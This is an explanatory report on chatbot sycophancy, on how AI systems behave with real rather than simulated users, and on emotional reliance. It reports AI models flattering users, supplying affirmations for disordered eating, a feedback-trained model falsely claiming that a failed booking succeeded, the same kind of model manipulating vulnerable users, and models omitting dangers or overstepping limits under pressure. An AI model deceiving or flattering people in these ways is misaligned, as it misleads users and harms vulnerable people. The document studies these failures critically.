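GPT-4o has medical knowledge regardless of its instructions, which may have helped it mention the symptoms that mattered. But simulated users also differ from people on tasks that require no expertise. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent changes flights or handles returns for a simulated customer. The study compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the customer's place in the benchmark's 165 tasks.

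The simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On Zhou and colleagues' 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators.

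Some of this comes from how developers build the simulators. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that the instructions for the simulated customer in τ-bench let it end the conversation only when it has achieved its assigned goal. Real customers often decide that a refund isn't worth the trouble, but the simulated customer can't give up. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing, and found a large gap in behavior there too.

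The human customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were paid to play a part, so they may not have behaved quite like travellers with a cancelled flight. The findings still matter for interpreting Kirgis and colleagues' conversations about delusions, where the user was also a language model. The comparison between ChatGPT and the API is fairly sound because the same simulated user talked to both. But the conversations are much weaker evidence of how often ChatGPT flatters real people in distress.

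### Newer models and other users

Bean and colleagues at Oxford collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. They regard their results as a lower bound on performance, though they doubt that higher benchmark scores will automatically help users. They also used APIs and their own chat window, so they did not test ChatGPT as customers get it. That could matter a good deal. In Pu and colleagues' comparison, the product changed how often the model asked for more information, and a chatbot that asks more questions might recover some of the information users leave out.

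The participants also were not ill. They received £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms, and a person frightened by their own symptoms might describe them either more carefully or less carefully. None of the newer trials below repeats the Oxford design with the general public and current models, but together they give some idea of what might have changed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared two groups of novices doing laboratory work. One group had internet access, and the other had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Researchers chose those models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. Among the 153 novices, access to the models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. So the gap between test scores and what beginners achieve remained with 2025 models,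 although handling cells and liquids takes manual skill that no chatbot can provide.

People with some medical training do better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed patients with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. With the model, 85.3% of students correctly diagnosed a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, while none of those without it did. Medical students know which findings to type in and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, the two steps where the Oxford participants went wrong.

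Even doctors don't necessarily add anything to a strong model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. People can improve on the results of a weaker model. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), which tested assistants that look things up in documents, people working with a model beat the model alone. The smaller models gained most from human involvement, and a model with 8 billion parameters caught up with one of 70 billion. So people don't always get worse results than the model does alone. Results seem to suffer most when the model knows far more about the subject than the person using it, which is also when people are most likely to ask it.

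Designing the chatbot to run the interview may fix part of the problem. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. It suggests that the approach is feasible under supervision, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients would do better with the chatbot than without it. Current products can also misjudge urgency even when the user isn't confused, as an evaluation of ChatGPT Health found.

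### When the question is too narrow

In the Oxford trial, the model often lacked a fact or gave a muddled answer. But an exchange can also go wrong when the model has every fact and answers the question correctly and clearly. This can happen when the information provided contains evidence of a danger the user didn't ask about, and the reply doesn't mention it.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured this with 64 invented radiology reports. Each described a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin gave every report to four models with three instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one told the model to report only the nodule.

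With the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding essentially every time. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. With the strict instruction, no model ever reported it.

The "inattentional gap" is the difference between how often a model reports a danger when asked an open question and how often it does so when given a narrow task. Shin counts only cases in which the model reported the danger when asked openly, so an inability to recognise it can't explain the gap. The models completed the assigned nodule work-up in 91% of cases overall, so they would have scored well on a test that graded only the work-up.

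Under the strict instruction, the models seem to have simply done what they were told, so a score of zero there is not very informative. The focused instruction is different, because a doctor who asks for a detailed look at a nodule has not asked anybody to leave out a collapsed lung. It makes little difference to the patient whether the omission came from following instructions. Shin argues that instructions cause the same omission in people, and cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma.

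The length of the answer seems to matter. In a further experiment with 24 of the reports, replacing the open instruction with a single narrow question about the nodule cut the average answer from 1,770 characters to 189, and mentions of the danger fell almost to zero. When Shin added more questions about the nodule, the answers grew longer and the Claude models began to mention the danger again. The OpenAI models did not, so length can't be the whole explanation. Still, companies that tell a chatbot to be brief may make it less likely to mention a danger.

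Stronger models did not reliably do better. Under the narrow instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5 never reported it, but many of its responses were empty, leaving only nine cases for the focused comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting the danger in 83 to 96% of cases under the narrow instructions, and still in 96% when Shin told it that mentioning anything else would count as failing the task. This suggests that developers can train away the gap, or at least greatly reduce it.

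A product can also use a second model to check the first. Shin gave a second model GPT-4o mini's reports and the original findings, and asked it to flag anything critical that the reports had left out. It found the missing danger in all 24 cases. On 24 matched reports with no second danger, it raised three false alerts. That rate, about 12%, would be high for a busy hospital, but a consumer app could often handle an alert by adding one sentence to its answer.

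The study is small, which limits what one can conclude from it. The reports came from templates, language models did the grading, and Shin only spot-checked their decisions. In a parallel experiment, GPT-4o counted ribs in chest images and never mentioned a yellow star pasted over the lung. That experiment used only 12 images, two of which turned out not to be X-rays. The study also didn't involve consumers. A question about ibuprofen dosage from someone whose saved notes mention warfarin has the same form as Shin's cases, but it is unknown how often chat apps would miss the connection.

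### AI tutors

Education is a useful comparison because researchers have tested AI tutors on large numbers of real students over weeks or years. These trials measure whether students learn more when they have access to a model that can plainly do the coursework, but they don't compare students with the model working alone. Three trials from 2026 had different results. All three report the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

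The most favourable of the three studies, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), took place in Sierra Leone. Teachers in 24 classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, while 24 other classrooms had their usual lessons. Classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.49. The trial enrolled 1,763 students, and the AEA RCT Registry lists final test results for 1,637. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company set and scored the exams.

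Students there used the chatbot in lessons led by a teacher, who introduced the topic and prepared the opening prompts. They worked in pairs, then discussed what they had learned as a class. Google and Fab AI themselves say the teachers' contribution was essential. The students who were already good at mathematics gained most, which suggests that students need some knowledge of a subject to use an AI tutor well, much as the medical students did.

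*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, during their regular remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints instead of answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Based on earlier research, the same practice without the tutor would be expected to raise scores by about as much.

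A simple explanation, supported by the message logs, is that most students made little use of Khanmigo. Nearly every student tried it at least once, but the typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, about using Khanmigo as a good tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the platform's founder, stresses the estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. That figure is fair for the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show that the AI contributed anything.

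The third trial found that an AI tutor can make students' results worse. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, which was not statistically significant. Students with the tutor also participated less in the course's online learning system, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated loss in grades was greater for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tutor displaced work students would otherwise have done. With only 30 instructors, the size of the effect on grades is uncertain, but the large drop in participation also appears in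 the full sample.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), however, found a learning gain of 0.32 standard deviations among university students when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. The trial measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. As in Sierra Leone, teachers had decided what the AI was for. Khan Academy instead redesigned its platform so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice. It introduced the full redesign after the Tennessee trial had ended, so Oreopoulos and Low couldn't measure whether the automatic start makes students talk to the tutor more.

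## How training for user approval made ChatGPT less safe

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained on users' reactions. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was noticeably more sycophantic.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Some of the flattery was only embarrassing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, mention a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that it had potential. Other replies were dangerous. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

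### How reward signals add up

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the most detailed account of the training. OpenAI takes a language model and trains it on example answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which may include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

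The simplest way to combine two signals is a weighted sum:

total reward = (weight of main signal × main score) + (weight of approval × approval score)

Suppose a woman asks whether she should put her savings into her brother's restaurant. The model writes a candid answer, which points out that the plan has no budget for rent, and a flattering one, which praises her loyalty and courage. The scores below are invented.

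| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights 1 and 0 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The candid answer still scores higher on the main signal, which has more than twice the weight of approval. But it leads by only 0.2 there and trails by 0.6 on approval, so the flattering answer gets the higher total. If the weights add up to 1, this happens whenever approval's weight is above 0.25, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

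OpenAI has not published the actual weights of its reward signals, but it describes the same kind of shift. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small difference in reward can change a model's behaviour a lot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard form of this training, which raises the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. A number called β sets how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to that starting point. If only two answers are possible, ideal training multiplies the odds of the flattering one by e^(β × d), where d is its reward minus the other answer's. Suppose the model starts out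 giving each answer half the time and β is 10. With the main signal alone, the flattering answer's reward is 0.2 lower, so its share falls to 12%. With the mixed weights, its reward is 0.04 higher, so its share rises to 60%. If β is 50, the same 0.04 difference raises its share to 88%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a small amount of training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with a user's false belief receive higher rewards on average than answers that correct it. A model that already corrects users almost every time barely changes, because it produces few agreeing answers for the training to reinforce.

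Meta ran a similar experiment and published the weights it gave each reward. Users of its chatbot could put a heart on a reply, which they did for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes training a second model to predict the hearts and using its predictions as a reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the researchers tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, but the objectives still competed. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell in Meta's internal tests. The heart predictor also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. When the researchers pushed too hard for hearts, the model began to end its replies with lines such as "Bye!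 Sending Love!"

### Were the thumbs to blame?

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can rerun the training to check it. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and added newer data. OpenAI initially concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that the teams investigating the update found it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

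Research on other models complicates the idea that chatbots flatter people simply because people train them to. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

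*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human preference judgments. The answers people preferred were only slightly more agreeable than the ones they rejected, and often the agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But the collections differed sharply when users made moral claims that were wrong. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, whose annotators were recruited in five countries for a study of their values, people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an app probably resemble the Arena votes more, since they also come from people judging replies to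 their own messages.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because Yang and colleagues studied where sycophancy first comes from, while OpenAI was explaining why a model that was already somewhat sycophantic suddenly got worse. But the findings suggest that removing the thumbs signal would still leave some sycophancy.

### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it. One was offline testing, which used fixed sets of questions to cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

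Experienced employees also talked to the new version in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the employees' account makes the launch harder to excuse.

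The safety tests could stop a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. The woman with the restaurant question is not malicious, and praising her courage doesn't break any content rule. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It tested for problems such as deception too, but more to track progress than to block launches.

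The last step was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. The version that became the April update, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

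OpenAI therefore had to weigh favorable metrics against the unease of some testers. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers overruling the testers the biggest mistake. That seems right, but the testers had only an impression to set against several sets of measurements. A sycophancy test could have given them a measurement too.

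### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Complaints started right away. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. This was a quick fix, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a later model, notes that changing the system prompt affects answers less than further training does. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

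The earlier version, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore undid only the latest increase in sycophancy, and hundreds of millions of people were left with a model that OpenAI considered too flattering.

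### Why an A/B test can favour a harmful version

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both to train the April update and to evaluate it in an A/B test. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test, so the good result was partly a sign that the training had worked, but it couldn't show whether the responses deserved that approval.

Measuring approval more accurately would not solve this. Han and colleagues predicted how many hearts users would give each of ten versions of Meta's chatbot, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual results. They suggest using the predictor to help decide which versions to release, but warn that relying on it alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

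Users rate an answer on what they can see at the time. If the man with the sore knee gives his short ibuprofen answer a thumbs-up, the A/B test counts him as a satisfied user, even after he starts bleeding a week later. Return visits are ambiguous too, since people may come back to an app because it helps them or because they have come to rely on it emotionally.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one task the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another task the model acted as a therapist. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to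 manipulation, it learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with nearly everybody else.

An A/B test would miss this harm because the vulnerable users liked the answers. If 200 of 10,000 people in a test are encouraged to start drinking again and respond with a thumbs-up, their ratings raise the new version's score. The manipulative models also often scored no worse on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. It does show that feedback from a very small group can be enough to train a model to mistreat that group.

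### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a first explanation posted on 29 April, and in the longer account three days later, the company promised to:

- treat behaviour problems, including personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to the judgment of people who try the model by hand
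- improve its offline tests and A/B tests
- let volunteers try some versions before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- weight feedback towards users' long-term satisfaction
- let users choose between several personalities.

OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Measuring sycophancy is a much better use of an A/B test than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI gave only the relative change for these tests, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy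 still was.

One objection is that a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to flatter in ways the score doesn't catch. *GPT-5s are alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that subtler flattery is a large short-term improvement but expects the approach to fail in the long term. Independent results give OpenAI some support, at least on obvious flattery. In Kirgis and colleagues' 20-turn conversations, the average intensity of praise and flattery in the ChatGPT interface was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

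OpenAI also became more open about updates. When users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, it announced a warmer version and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The notice, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gave no figures. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's default models, compares them with several earlier versions on mental health, self-harm and other subjects, but has no section on sycophancy. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no sycophancy result either. OpenAI may well still run the tests, but these omissions make it harder for outsiders to follow the progress it reported with GPT-5.

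It is less clear that a bad test result now stops a launch. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for the previous default. OpenAI released it anyway because online testing had shown no increase in undesirable responses. This was a better reason than in April 2025, since OpenAI had checked for bad replies and not just whether users were happy. Still, it again put a reassuring online result ahead of a worrying offline one, and a small online test can easily miss a rare harm.

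The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How sycophantic are newer chatbots?

The amount of sycophancy found in recent models depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used older tests, such as whether a model takes back a correct answer when the user objects, and 22 of its 24 results for recent models were zero. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found far more sycophancy in questions about images. On one set, Gemini 3 Flash gave in 25.7% of the time when the user applied pressure in a single message and 87.8% of the time when the user did so over several turns.

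The broadest comparison of consumer apps is *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). It used personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where members judge who was at fault. Klem and Peters gave four chatbots 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and measured how often the replies validated the writer, softened their criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. They also presented 1,000 other conflicts from both sides, and counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it told both parties they were not at fault. The table combines all four measures.

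| Chatbot | Sycophantic in the app | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

ChatGPT's app had the highest rate of sycophancy more than a year after the rollback, though OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.3 as the default model. The four in five replies counted as sycophantic were not necessarily harmful. A reply can count as sycophantic for acknowledging somebody's feelings, which is often just polite, and Reddit votes are not a reliable guide to right and wrong. The two-sided test is stronger evidence, because a chatbot that tells both parties in a dispute that they were not at fault has contradicted itself. On that test, ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app than through the API.

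Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their consumer apps to be warm, though they could not test this. Memory may also contribute. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

### Are users entitled to the manner they prefer?

Many people liked the warmer ChatGPT. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI soon said it would bring GPT-4o back, and later let customers choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, and OpenAI reasonably argued that one default could not suit them all. Some users prefer a gentle assistant to a blunt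 one, as some patients prefer a gentle doctor, and a company has no obvious right to overrule that preference.

This is a good argument for letting people choose a tone, but training a model to change its tone can also change the content of its answers. Klem and Peters cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that offers a "friendly" setting should therefore test it separately for sycophancy.

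It is a much weaker argument for training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Someone who picks a personality from a menu knows what they are choosing, affects only their own chats and can change it back. A thumbs-up used in training helps to change the answers everyone gets, including people who want candour. The person who gave it may also not know what the answer left out. The man with the sore knee may well prefer short, friendly replies, but he has not chosen an app that doesn't ask what else he is taking.

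## Long conversations, emotional reliance and rare harms at large scale

ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). As a conversation grows longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

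### Why long conversations are harder

A chat model doesn't retain a conversation between messages, so each time the user writes, the product sends it the exchange so far, or as much of it as fits. At first that text may be mostly the system prompt, but by the hundredth exchange it is mostly conversation, including 99 of the model's own replies. Models tend to continue in the manner of the text they receive. If the earlier replies went along with a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on him, another such reply becomes more likely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models' responses to prompts such as a moral dilemma changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion.

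Training may not prepare a model for long-term use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people keep using them for months.

Signs of danger can also be far apart. Suppose a woman writes that she can't go on, and two hours later asks for help with a goodbye letter to her colleagues. A filter that checks one message at a time would not flag the request, because people often write such letters when they change jobs. The model has her earlier message, but has to connect it to the request. If she starts a new chat before asking about the letter, the model may not have the earlier message.

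A longer conversation gives safeguards more chances to fail, even if they don't weaken. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of breaking a rule, 33% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a simulated patient talks to a chatbot for up to 20 turns, moving gradually from everyday stress to riskier subjects, and the conversation ends at the first breach. If more conversations have a breach by turn 20 than by turn 5, the cause could be weaker safeguards, harder questions or the larger number of replies.

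### Tests of longer conversations

Experiments that vary conversation length have had mixed results. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers took simulated mental-health conversations that had stopped early and extended them to ten turns. The average score for concerning behaviour rose by a modest 5.4%, and 83.5% of the conversations kept their original classification.

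*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system that performed about as well in conversations of 11 to 18 turns as in shorter ones. Its developers contrast this with the well-documented decline in language models' performance as conversations grow, even within eight turns. A separate system that monitors the whole conversation may therefore stay reliable for longer than safeguards trained into the model, but this evidence comes from one system tested by its developers.

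What users say can matter as much as how long the conversation lasts, and a long conversation gives them many opportunities to push back on answers. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) covers 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots accessed through APIs. When the simulated teenager pushed back, the chatbots more often overstepped the limits set for diagnosing mental illness, discussing medication and discussing substance misuse. Failure rates in these three areas rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the pattern held for more than 80% of the chatbots when no system prompt told them to expect a teenager.

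These tests are short compared with real use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* notes that people's conversations with chatbots often run to tens or hundreds of rounds, so a test of 10 or 20 turns may cover only the beginning.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the May tests must have been harder or scored differently. As with its sycophancy results for GPT-5, OpenAI gave only the relative change, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 40% to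 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The May update also dealt with danger signs spread across separate chats. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about serious risks, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later conversations. OpenAI reports 39% better performance on suicide and self-harm across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. These notes might catch a case like the woman's goodbye letter.

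### How reliance can develop

To identify emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Enjoying a chatbot or using it often is not enough on its own.

Emotional reliance could begin when somebody who has argued with a friend opens an app at three in the morning and gets a patient reply at once. If this brings relief, the person has a reason to return after the next argument and a little less reason to call the friend. Zhang, a researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, compares AI companionship to a "social snack", a short-term fix that lacks what people need in the long run.

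Kirk and colleagues tested part of this process in a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, simulated emotion and confided in the user. They randomly assigned each participant to one version and to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

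The researchers wanted to know whether people would keep "wanting" an experience after "liking" it less, as can happen with gambling. To some extent they did. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. Their interest in future AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher.

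Among individual participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a warmer version instead of a colder one. For warm versions combined with emotional topics, the estimate is one in 11. They call this the "number needed to harm", but that term overstates what they measured, since the pattern is a possible sign of dependence, not an injury. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

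Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and was lower with the most intense version. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak, so general-purpose assistants may encourage attachment even if nobody designed them as companions. The changing ratings also add to the problem with OpenAI's A/B tests, because a company that compared two versions for only a few days would see most of the warmer version's early lead and little of its decline.

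The warmth created some demand for more conversation, but using a warm version for a month made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence isn't enough to show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

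### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) together ran the best-known trial of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

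They detected no significant effect of the voice or the topic on any of these outcomes. But in every group, participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI's companion study, found a similar association in records of ordinary ChatGPT use. The heaviest users, such as those in the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less socialising.

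People are most likely to remember the association with heavy use, but Fang and colleagues randomised only the voice and the topic. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), concludes that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. Along with Kirk and colleagues' results, this suggests that using AI can lead people to use it more, at least slightly.

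### Does loneliness lead to heavy use, or heavy use to loneliness?

A man who has just been through a divorce may spend his evenings with a chatbot because he is lonely. He would appear in the data as a lonely heavy user even if the chatbot had no effect on him. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to the apps during loneliness, grief or a breakup. The same project found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in the Reddit posts of people who used Replika, a companion app, than in those of similar people who didn't. The researchers tried to correct for other differences, but it would be hard to correct for a breakup that somebody never mentioned online.

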